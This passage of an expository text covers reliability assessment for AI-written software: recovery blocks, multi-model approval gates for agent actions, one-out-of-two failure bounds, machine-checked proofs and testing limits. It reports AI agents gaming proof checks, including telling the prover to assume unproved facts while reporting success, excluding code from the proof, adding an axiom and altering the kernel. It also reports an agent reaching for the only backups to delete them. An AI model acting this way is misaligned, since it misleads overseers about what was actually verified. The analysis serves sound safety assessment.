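The program should therefore prepare the payments without sending them. An acceptance test can check that everyone on the list is an employee, that nobody appears twice and that the total is within the budget. A small separate component then sends the approved payments. People have to verify this component carefully, because it must not send any payment twice if it crashes halfway through and restarts. The acceptance test becomes the last chance to catch a mistake, but a list that swaps two employees' salaries would pass all three checks.

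Once the company has sent the money, it can only compensate for a mistake, for instance by asking for the money back. Recovery blocks have no procedure for compensation. After a block has accepted a result, the only remedy is to restore the earlier state of a larger block that contains it, if the larger block has not yet finished.

Messages between programs cause a related problem, which Randell's group named the domino effect. Suppose an order program sends a message to a stock program at 12:05, then has to return to its state at noon. The stock program must then return to a state from before 12:05. If its last saved state is from 11:50, and it sent the order program a message at 11:55, the order program must return to a state from before 11:55. A single error can use up all the saved states of both programs this way. The group proposed "conversations", in which programs that exchange messages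 start a recovery block together and leave it only when all their results are acceptable. Melliar-Smith considered this elegant but doubted that developers would use it, because it forces them to structure their programs very differently.

### Keeping the old program

An AI-written change usually replaces a working program, which can serve as the alternate in a recovery block. Melliar-Smith credits NASA staff with the idea of using recovery blocks for updating working programs. Engineers first validate a simple flight-control program and its acceptance test at great expense. Later versions, which might save fuel or give a smoother ride, can run only as the primary, while the original program and test always stay in place. This protects the system as long as the test is rigorous and the old program can still do the job.

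Few business programs have a test that good, so their developers rely on weaker methods, such as running the old and new programs side by side. If AI has rewritten a billing program, the new version can receive a copy of every request for a month while customers continue to get bills from the old one. Somebody has to decide whether each difference in the results comes from a fault in one of the programs or from an intended change. Matching results show only that the new program behaves like the old one, including its mistakes. The developers also have to stop the new program from sending anything, so the comparison does not test the code that sends the bills.

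A staged release gives the new version to a few customers first. Suppose it fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and customers make a million demands a day in total. Releasing it to everyone would cause about 100 failures on the first day. Releasing it to 1% would cause about one, though there is a 37% chance of none, in which case the developers would see no reason to stop. A trial also misses faults that appear only on later demands, such as the calendar function's error for 2100. Customers in effect do the acceptance testing, and they may not notice a slightly wrong bill for weeks. The damage can also extend beyond the trial group, since a program serving 1% of customers may be able to delete the database that all customers use.

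Rollback, which means reinstalling the old version, is quick if the fault is only in the code, but it does not repair data. If the new version has been saving prices without the cents, reinstalling the old one will not recover the missing cents. The company may have a backup from before the release, but restoring it would erase every order placed since.

### Gates for changes that AI agents propose

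AI agents can also change running systems directly, by editing permissions, opening network ports or deleting files. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space and finds a directory named "/backups/active/". It takes "active" to mean backups still in progress and prepares to delete them, although they are the only copies that could be used to restore the database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access controls would allow it.

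In He and Yu's design, the agent cannot run the command itself. It submits a structured proposal and its evidence to a panel of two, four or seven AI validators. The validators have roles such as security auditor or database administrator, and can read data but not change anything. A separate gate carries out the change only if enough of the weighted vote is in favour and no validator with a veto confidently objects.

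The size of the panel depends on a risk score, which takes into account how irreversible the change is. He and Yu base this score on the largest of several risks instead of their average, so deleting the only backup can score high even if the data are not confidential.

They tested the design on synthetic scenarios, with 120 unsafe and 250 safe ones in the main comparison, and ran each five times.

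| Who checks the proposal | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved an unsafe change in about 2 of 600 trials. A panel using a single model did no better than the agent checking its own work, though that panel used a compact model that may have been weaker. Median checking times ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, which is acceptable for a change of permissions but too slow for individual network requests.

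The 0.3% approval rate for unsafe changes may not hold in real systems. The scenarios came from templates that He and Yu wrote, and they used other scenarios from the same collection to set the validators' weights. In a simulation where the validators' failures were fully correlated, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. Even at the measured rates, if the gate reviewed batches of 10,000 proposals and 1% were unsafe, it would approve about one unsafe change every three batches and reject about 300 safe changes per batch.

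He and Yu prove one property, which they call gate integrity: no change can take place without a current proposal, its evidence and valid signed votes from the correct validators. The proof assumes that the gate works correctly, its keys are secure and there is no other route to the system. An emergency override, which they consider necessary, is such a route. The proof also does not cover whether the validators judged the proposal correctly. Unlike a simplex monitor, which accepts a command because the machine can still recover afterwards, the gate relies on approval from a panel of models.

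*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the panel's judgement with explicit checks for industrial plants. The framework only evaluates proposed actions and does not control a plant. An AI system may correctly recognise that a chemical reactor is losing cooling and still recommend something dangerous, or rely on a faulty flow sensor, so the framework assesses the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. It checks the evidence, the AI's authority to act and the predicted physical consequences, and a good result on one check cannot make up for failing another. Asking a person to decide can count as the right action. A pass applies only to one proposed action under one description of the plant, and engineers still have to establish that the description is right.

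## What a proof of the simple part buys

Simplex monitors, fallback controllers and acceptance tests all depend on a small component that people have verified. Verification can go wrong, so an assessor needs to know how much safety a component adds when it is only probably free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked this out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* for one-out-of-two systems, in which either part can make the system safe by itself.

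### The two shutdown systems at Sizewell B

Their work began in the early 1990s, when one of them helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its backup components. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 1,000.

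The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less than the primary. Its design is simple enough that engineers might claim it has no design faults. A regulator would be unlikely to accept this as certain, but might accept it as probable.

Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. A perfect component can still break a minor requirement, for instance by recording the wrong time in a log. The *probability of imperfection* is the chance that a component contains a fault that could cause a critical failure.

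### Why these two numbers can be multiplied

Call the complex part A and its pfd pA. Call the simple part B and its probability of imperfection pB. If both numbers are known, the argument takes three steps:

1. If B is perfect, it handles every demand, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect and A fails.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails on every demand on which A fails.
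3. The chance that A fails on the next demand is pA whether or not B is perfect. B either contains a fault or does not before the demand arrives, and this has no influence on which demand comes next.

Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

If pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01, the system's pfd is at most 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Multiplying two pfds would not be valid, because two ordinary programs tend to fail on the same hard demands. But imperfection is a property of the whole program and does not vary between demands, so the calculation does not involve the difficulty function.

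*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this kind of reasoning with two urns. One contains all possible demands, and its black balls are the demands on which A fails. The other contains all the programs that B's development process might have produced, and its black balls are the bad programs. Drawing a black ball from one urn does not change the chance of drawing one from the other.

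The bound is probably much too high in most cases, because a B with one obscure fault would still catch most of A's failures. But it relies on B being free of critical faults, and no amount of successful operation can distinguish a perfect program from one that fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues therefore also allow B to be "quasi-perfect", with a pfd of at most some small ε. The bound then becomes ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB, where pB is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect.

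This relaxation can make the bound on the system's pfd much weaker. If ε is 0.0001 and a reactor needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years, there is a 99% chance that B never fails. But with the values of pA and pB above, the bound rises from 0.00001 to about 0.00011.

### Doubts about both parts at once

In practice nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's uncertainties about them may be correlated. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the developers understood the requirements well. If they did, pA is 0.0002 and pB is 0.002. If they did not, pA is 0.0018 and pB is 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the two products is about 0.000016, while the product of the averages is 0.00001.

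The worst case is a wrong statement of the critical property itself. If the requirements give too high a temperature limit for the reactor, both systems will wait too long, and a flawless proof that B obeys the limit will not help. Littlewood and Rushby add a third number, C, for the probability that A and B have some such fault in common. They assume that the system is then certain to fail, which gives the bound

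C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

Here pA and pB are the assessor's average estimates given that there is no common fault. With C at 0.00001 and the other values as before, the bound is about 0.00002.

C limits what better engineering of A and B can achieve. If pA and pB were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be just over 1 in 100,000. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a pfd below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, which Littlewood and Rushby interpret as an allowance for doubts that never fully go away.

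Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid estimating C with a method whose motto is "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too, can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million. The method places no useful limit on the pfd in the remaining 15% of cases, so it does not give an overall probability of failure.

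The least certain number is pB. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for well-verified components, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection. Testing can directly support an estimate of pA, but an estimate of pB depends largely on how much the assessor trusts the analysis of B.

### Monitors and false alarms

The same reasoning applies to a monitor that raises an alarm when a complex program does something unsafe. Suppose the program breaks a safety rule once every 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The rate of undetected violations is then at most one per 10 million hours, plus the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor.

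A monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, and then the complex program cannot compensate. The rate of false alarms is at most the rate for an imperfect monitor multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, again plus an addition for shared parts. If a false alarm only makes a pilot check the fuel gauges, the probability of imperfection need not be very low. If a false alarm does serious harm, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this probability may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

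In May 1997, a false alarm blanked the pilots' main instrument displays on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, while they were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat any reported roll faster than 40 degrees a second as faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset part of the electronics. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof of its code would not have revealed the problem.

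Fear of false alarms can cause the opposite problem. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands. An independent monitor could detect the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

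### What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

The strongest evidence for a low pB is a computer-checked proof, which covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so people do not have to read the proof. The programming language Dafny has a built-in verifier that finds many of the steps automatically.

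However, a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The calendar function without the century rule always returns 365 or 366, so a proof of that property would succeed even though the function is wrong for some century years. This is why Littlewood and Rushby do not equate a valid proof with perfection.

A proof about a running program also needs a model of the computer. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that AI agents wrote together with a Lean proof that it never crashes, whatever program a user gives it. The engine generates machine code as it runs, and attackers often take over web browsers through faults in this kind of software. The proof is about the finished machine code, so a fault in the compiler that produced the engine cannot invalidate it. People still have to trust the formal description of the processor, the model of how Linux treats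 a program, and Lean's checking. The proof does not show that the engine calculates the right answers or ever finishes.

Two bugs remained after the first complete proof. Some processors can keep running old instructions after a program has replaced them, unless the program asks Linux to clear the stored copies. The engine made this request but did not check whether it succeeded. The engine also assumed that memory addresses would fit into 48 bits, which is not true on every machine. The agent that wrote the proofs had also written the model of Linux, and that model contained the same optimistic assumptions as the engine. An agent based on a different AI model found both problems within minutes. Once the model of Linux was corrected, the proof failed at the faulty code.

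Comparing a model with real equipment can expose such errors too. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. They ran 77 test programs on an emulator and on other implementations of the processor, and found 35 differences from their model. For example, the model's disk always carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes did not. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V processor description that the proof relied on.

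If a proof is about source code instead of machine code, we must also trust the compiler. This applies to Philipp (2026), *The Prover Is the Judge*, which describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proofs.

### How AI has changed the price

Before AI, proofs of this size were rare because they took so much labour. According to Ebner, the verification of seL4, another small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, about 11 for the proof and the rest for tools and frameworks. Recent projects needed much less human work.

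| Project | Program | Proof | Human time | Main property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeJIT | 6,500 lines of C | 485,000 lines of Lean | One researcher, four weeks | Never crashes |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines of Rocq | Two researchers, 102 days | Kernel stays safe; several commands produce only permitted output |
| Philipp's collection | 77,700 lines of SPARK | 49,280 automatically generated proof tasks | About 16 hours of supervision for three of the modules | Mostly the absence of run-time errors |

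Ebner typed about 180 prompts, 68 of them variations on "Excellent work, please continue!" Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 and spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. Their agents proved properties of xv6, a kernel that people had already written, and found 11 bugs in it in the process. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less labour than verifying similar code by hand, but bases this on a single comparison with a junior developer.

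Benchmarks show that AI has improved quickly at smaller tasks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that AI could write both a program and its proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny and 27% in Lean, mostly with under 100 lines of code. It also reports that success at formal verification rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year.

Larger programs were harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write and prove the code for each of 43 software projects in Lean. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The number of completed projects matters more for a component that has to be perfect, because a fatal fault may violate the one property left unproved. SafeJIT's agents used a newer model and had four weeks instead of 90 minutes.

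### Proofs of the wrong property

A high rate of accepted proofs can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), an AI system wrote Dafny programs for a set of standard exercises, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of them. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the statement of what must be true of a program's result, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The 99.1% is therefore almost useless as a measure of correctness. The missing postconditions are not evidence that the AI was avoiding hard proofs, because the study reproduced an earlier method whose example prompt contained none.

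A postcondition can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose postcondition only requires the result to be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes the verifier.

Their own system always connects the proof to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8% did on another. If B came from a process with the lower failure rate, pB would be at least 0.115. With pA at 0.001 and pB at 0.115, the bound on the system's pfd would be 0.000115, which is more than ten times higher than with a pB of 0.01 but still well below A's own pfd.

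The consequences are much worse if A and B follow the same wrong specification. The error then belongs in C, which a low pA does not reduce, and the bound rises above 11%. Testing A against an independent oracle would expose a gross mistake in the specification, but might miss one that matters only on rare demands.

In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two values in the formula for the keys that protect an SSH connection, a common way to log in to a remote computer. Every proof succeeded because none required the right formula, a gap in the specification that ordinary proofs could not reveal. The fault appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a separately written program, and could not decrypt it. In another module, an encoding routine was right for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones, and only standard test data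 revealed the error.

Human review of specifications helps but does not catch every error. Ye and colleagues had people review every specification in their benchmark, then let agents try to prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it. The agents found several errors that the reviewers had missed. This method cannot detect a specification that is possible to satisfy but describes the wrong behavior.

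### One AI for both parts

If an AI model writes both A and B, the two may well contain the same mistakes. This could be fatal in a voting system, but the bound pA × pB doesn't require different authors, because it already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. pB still has to be low, and a proof checker can reject a faulty B without relying on the model that wrote it.

This works only if the AI cannot change what the checker must check. When Philipp's agent could not complete some proofs, it told the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded code from the proof instead. One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents could not prove a routine correct because of a bug it had not recognised, so it altered the kernel and added an axiom, a statement that the proof checker accepts without proof.

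People can detect many of these evasions without reading the proof. At each milestone, Ebner checked that the proof had no gaps, that it used only the expected axioms and that the theorem had not changed. But a theorem can be inadequate from the start. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a theorem that xv6's files would survive a power failure, but later learned that it assumed every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document but mentioned it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

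One AI can therefore write A, B and the proof of B, but somebody else should write or review the critical property and the model of the environment. A different AI model can help, as it did for SafeJIT, though models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. The property must be the one that matters for safety. Much of the AI-written code above has been proved only not to crash, and the same could be proved of a shutdown program that never shuts down the reactor.

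A larger B usually needs a longer statement of what it must do, which is a reason to keep B small even when proofs are easy to produce. To understand the main theorem about xv6, a reader needs 4,627 lines of definitions and another 21,212 lines describing the processor. The kernel itself has only 6,657 lines. Other projects can reuse and check the processor description, but the other definitions are specific to this proof. A rule for when to shut down a reactor may fit on a page, which makes it much easier for engineers to check that it is the right rule.

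## How much margin can be shown by testing

Most AI-written programs come without a proof, so an assessor has to judge them by running them. If a program passes n tests on randomly chosen demands without a failure, the assessor can claim a pfd below about 3/n at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as in the election audit. A target of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests, and a target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

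Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), wants more confidence than that for safety systems. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, gives about 46,000 as the number of failure-free tests needed to show a pfd of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence. The mix of tests has to match the demands the system will meet in service, and every test has to start with the system in the same state. If the system fails a test, its developers must correct it and test the new version. A project whose AI agents change the code every day would therefore have to restart the count every day.

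### Ten billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long this kind of testing would take for aircraft. If the chance of a failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, the mean time to failure must be at least about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. At that rate, ten copies running side by side would take 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

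Computing is much cheaper now, and a million simulated copies would need only about 14 months. But somebody would have to supply realistic flights for all of them and decide whether each output was right. Butler and Finelli allow that testers could reach the target in 16 days if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, but flight-control software typically handles at least ten inputs a second.

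Testers might also try to extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Voting does not avoid the problem. The probability that a majority of three versions fails is

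P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2P(all three fail)

If the failures are independent, each of the first three terms is the product of two probabilities that testers can measure separately. Otherwise, each term is a single probability that must be below the target for the whole system, and measuring it takes about as long as testing the whole system.

Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Now suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failures, and the testers might take that as evidence of independence. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute a model of coincident failures but can never confirm it for software this reliable.

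### What disagreements reveal

Comparing two versions' outputs requires no oracle, so a computer can do it millions of times. Each run has one of three results: the outputs differ, both are right, or both are wrong in the same way. If each input has only one right output, at least one version is wrong whenever they differ. Call the rate of disagreement d, the rate of disagreements in which both versions are wrong b, and the rate of identical wrong outputs w. The average error rate of the two versions is then

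d/2 + b/2 + w

If two versions disagree on a fraction d of inputs, at least one is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least d/2. Comparing them gives no upper limit, because it can't detect errors when both produce the same wrong output. In the launch interceptor experiment, two AI-written versions with only the circumcircle fault would probably never have disagreed, although each failed on 419 inputs in a million.

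Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used this reasoning to estimate how often a model's programs are wrong. They define *incoherence* as the probability that two programs, drawn separately from the same model for the same task, give different outputs on a random input. Their theorem is

incoherence ≤ 2 × error

where error is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output on a random input. The proof takes one step. If two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than twice the chance for a single program. This holds even if the programs' failures are strongly correlated. It does require each input to have a single right output, because otherwise two correct programs can disagree and raise a false alarm. The random inputs also have to resemble those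 the program will receive in use.

An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), describes the experiment. Sixteen models each wrote ten programs for every task in two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task and used the reference solutions only to count errors. Among the tasks where a model made any error, its programs disagreed with one another at least once on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks. These figures are the basis for the paper's claim to find about two-thirds of incorrect programs without false alarms.

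How often a model's programs disagreed on tasks where it made errors varied widely between models. A small Llama model's programs disagreed on more than 90% of these tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet's disagreed on only 40% of them in MBPP and 28% in HumanEval, because it tended to repeat the same mistake. Sonnet made the fewest errors on HumanEval, but accurate models don't always repeat their mistakes this way. DeepSeek's R1 was nearly as accurate there, and its programs disagreed on 75% of the tasks with errors.

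The lower bound can also be far below the true error. On MBPP, Sonnet's average incoherence was 4.5%, so by the theorem its average error is at least 2.3%. Its error measured against the reference solutions was 27%. Some of that gap may come from ambiguous task descriptions or wrong reference solutions, both of which Valentin and colleagues acknowledge are possible. Even on tasks where all ten of a model's programs agreed on every comparison, the average error across the 16 models was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval.

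With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks that had errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised that share only from 68% to 74%. An assessor with a fixed budget should therefore add programs before adding inputs, although neither can expose an error that all the programs share.

### Two bills for the oracle

Suppose two versions run on a million random inputs and disagree on 400. If a person needs five minutes to work out each right answer, checking all 400 takes about 33 hours. The checks show which version was wrong each time and probably expose several faults, or gaps in the specification.

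The other 999,600 outputs agree, but some of them may be wrong. If the pair stops whenever its versions disagree, only these wrong outputs are dangerous. To show at 95% confidence that identical wrong answers occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, the oracle has to check about 30,000 agreed outputs and find no errors. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours. Showing that a single program meets the same target takes the same number of checks. The pair may well be far more reliable than either version alone, but comparing the versions' outputs has not reduced the work needed to show it.

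Debugging makes the disagreement rate less informative. Once the developers have fixed the faults behind the 400 disagreements, the versions may agree on every input, and the estimated lower bound on their error would then fall to zero. But the versions would still give identical wrong answers as often as before, unless a fix also removed some of them.

A verified fallback reduces the amount of testing needed if it can make the system safe by itself. About 3,000 failure-free tests of the complex program support a pA near 0.001. If the proof and other evidence justify a pB of 0.01, the system's pfd is at most about 1 in 100,000, leaving aside faults that the two parts share. Direct testing would need about 300,000 runs to support that figure.

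| Claim | Outputs the oracle must check | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | None |
| Two versions give the same wrong output on fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | None |
| A complex program with a verified fallback fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 | A justified pB of 0.01 and a very low chance of shared faults |
| Any system fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000, from tests alone | 300,000 | None |

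A 95% confidence limit is not strictly a probability of failure, so multiplying it by pB mixes two kinds of number. But an assessor who considered every value of pA equally likely before testing would have an average estimate of about 1 in 3,000 after 3,000 failure-free tests, so using 0.001 is fairly cautious. pB still depends on the proof, so the fallback saves 297,000 tests only if people are right to trust both the proof and the property it proves.

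### Common-cause fractions

Safety engineers have long had to allow for redundant hardware that fails together, for example when a flood reaches both pumps. A simple method is to estimate the *common-cause fraction*, β, which is the share of one component's failures that disable the others at the same time. If two components each have a pfd of p, and either can do the job alone, the pair's pfd is about

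βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 0.001 and β at 5%, this is about 0.00005, which makes the pair 20 times more reliable than one component, compared with 1,000 times if the failures were independent. The first term dominates whenever p is much smaller than β, so the gain can't be much more than 1/β.

For identical copies of a program, β is usually set to 1. According to a research report written for ONR, nuclear risk models conservatively assume that one software failure disables every redundant component running that software. The report recommends guidance on improving this assumption where possible. The assumption would have been correct for Ariane 5's two inertial units, which ran the same software and failed from the same fault.

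Separately written versions should have a lower β, and experiments give a rough idea of how much lower. In the launch interceptor results reconstructed earlier, a single AI-written version failed on about 387 inputs in a million, and two versions chosen at random both failed on about 57. That makes β about 15% and limits the gain from a one-out-of-two pair to about sevenfold. These figures come from one task, so they can't be used as values for other software.

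Measuring β for a particular pair takes as many demands as testing the pair directly. To show that β is below 5%, a tester needs about 60 failures of one version, none of them shared by the other. If that version fails once in 1,000 demands, collecting 60 failures takes about 60,000 demands. Showing directly that the pair's pfd is below 0.00005 also takes about 60,000 demands.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, asked whether recording each version's failures would help an assessor judge the reliability of the pair. In one example, the versions had known probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and the assessor initially considered every possible pfd for the pair equally likely. After 10,000 demands without a coincident failure, the assessor could be 95% sure that the pair's pfd was below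 0.00029. If the records showed that one version had failed ten times and the other five, never on the same demand, the limit fell to 0.00018. Examining those 15 disagreements gives a useful gain, but the assessor must also know that none of the other 9,985 demands produced a coincident failure.

### Putting a number on doubt

Littlewood and Povyakalo began with a real protection system whose probability of failure on demand (pfd) had to be no worse than 1 in a million. Its engineers claimed pfds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for its two software channels and multiplied them. They believed both figures were so cautious that the result would hold even if the channels' failures were somewhat correlated. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that the engineers had not checked whether their caution about each channel's pfd was enough to offset their optimism in treating the failures as independent.

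Their alternative asks the assessor for a doubt D, the probability that the channels fail together more often than independent ones would. In the worst case, every failure of the more reliable channel is then shared. If the channels' pfds are known, the system's pfd is at most

(1 − D) × pA × pB + D × (the smaller of pA and pB)

where pB is now an ordinary pfd instead of a probability of imperfection. With both pfds at 0.001 and a doubt of 10%, the bound is about 0.0001, almost all of it from the second term. Failure-free tests of the whole system then lower the bound, because a pair that often failed together would probably have been caught. After 2,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.00002.

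The number of tests required depends heavily on the doubt, D. Suppose the channels have pfds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the target is 1 in a million. If D is 10%, the assessor needs 43,667 failure-free tests. If D is 1%, 1,055 are enough. Without any assumption about the two channels, the 3/n rule would require about 3 million. Tens of thousands of tests are feasible for some systems, and Littlewood and Povyakalo mention a plan for 50,000 on a proposed British reactor.

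There is little evidence on what D, the doubt that two versions fail independently, should be. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 139 of 162 pairs showed no significant sign of failing together more often than chance, which suggests a D of about 14%. Even this may be too low, since a strong correlation can go undetected in a pair with only a few failures. D should probably be much larger for AI-written versions. The equivalent figure was 66% for the contest programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested. If D is 66% and each version has a pfd of 0.001, the bound before any testing of the pair is 0.00066, hardly better than for one version. Contest programs are a poor guide to carefully built safety software, but a developer who wants to use a smaller D has to produce evidence for it.

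### What regulators accept

ONR is stricter than any of these formulas. It considers a pfd of 1 in 10,000 the best that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a strong justification, the limit is about 0.3. ONR cites Littlewood and Povyakalo's work, but says in its guide that whether assessors can multiply the figures for two complex computer-based systems "remains an open question despite significant research".

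If a plant needs a pfd below 1 in 10,000, ONR therefore expects one of its protection systems to be simple hardware. Sizewell B needed an overall pfd of 1 in 10 million, so its secondary system typically had to contribute 1 in 10,000. The argument for multiplying the two systems' figures relied on the secondary system's simple hardware. ONR may accept two different computer-based systems as a special case, but only after an analysis of everything that could make them fail together, a review of precedents and, where warranted, an independent assessment.

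The guide also warns against combining many small claims. If several lower-grade software systems each reduce the same risk a little, their combined credit should be no better than about 1 in 10. A developer who combines AI reviewers and automated checks might reasonably be as cautious, since three checks that each miss a tenth of faults may together miss more than one in a thousand.

Aviation regulators avoid the multiplication in a different way. According to the research report for ONR, the US Federal Aviation Administration focuses on how developers produced the software and whether they can trace requirements through to code and tests, instead of estimating the risk from the finished program. An assessor therefore has no pfd for either version to multiply.

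The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives guidance for reviewing how a plant's design copes with common-cause failures from hidden defects in digital systems. But a presidential order of May 2025 required the commission to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commission proposed a 553-page licensing rule in July 2026 and hoped to consider the final version around the end of the year.

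### Where the election comparison holds

Testing a program to estimate its error rate is like auditing an election. Sixty correct outputs support an error rate below 5%, just as sixty correctly read ballots do, and the length of the code matters no more than the size of the election. Comparing the outputs of two programs is likewise similar to comparing two makes of ballot scanner. If the scanners read a million ballots and differ on 400, officials can examine those 400 by hand. To estimate how many ballots both scanners misread in the same way, officials need to check a random sample of the paper ballots.

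Elections and programs differ in how low the error rate has to be. A candidate with a lead of 100,000 still wins if machines misread 100 ballots in a million, but if a program fails on 100 demands in a million, any one of those failures could be fatal. Suppose a system will face N demands over its life and the chance of even one failure must stay below 5%. Its pfd then has to be below about 0.05/N, and showing this takes about 60N tests. The number of tests therefore grows with the number of demands, whereas 60 ballots can be enough to check an election of any size.

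A reactor protection system that faces 100 demands in its lifetime needs about 6,000 tests, which is feasible. A program that handles a million demands a day would need 60 million tests for each day of service. With a verified fallback and a pB of 0.01, the complex program's permissible error rate is 100 times larger, so the requirement falls from 60 tests per demand to 0.6, again leaving aside shared faults.

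Auditing ballots has two further advantages over testing programs. A person can usually tell what a ballot says by looking at it, while working out the right output of a program may take hours. Auditors also sample the same ballots that decided the election, whereas testers have to guess what demands the program will face in future.

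## When faults are placed on purpose

Most demands on a program come from people who are not trying to make it fail, but an attacker can choose demands in order to cause a failure. The situation changes again when somebody has deliberately written the fault into the program.

### Chance, search and triggers

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability still applies when attacks are deliberate, because the system's owner does not know when the next successful attack will come or which weakness it will use. Some security specialists disagree, on the grounds that attackers know exactly what they are doing. But Littlewood and Strigini also point out that once attackers find a weakness, they may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it. A failure rate measured before the discovery then no longer applies.

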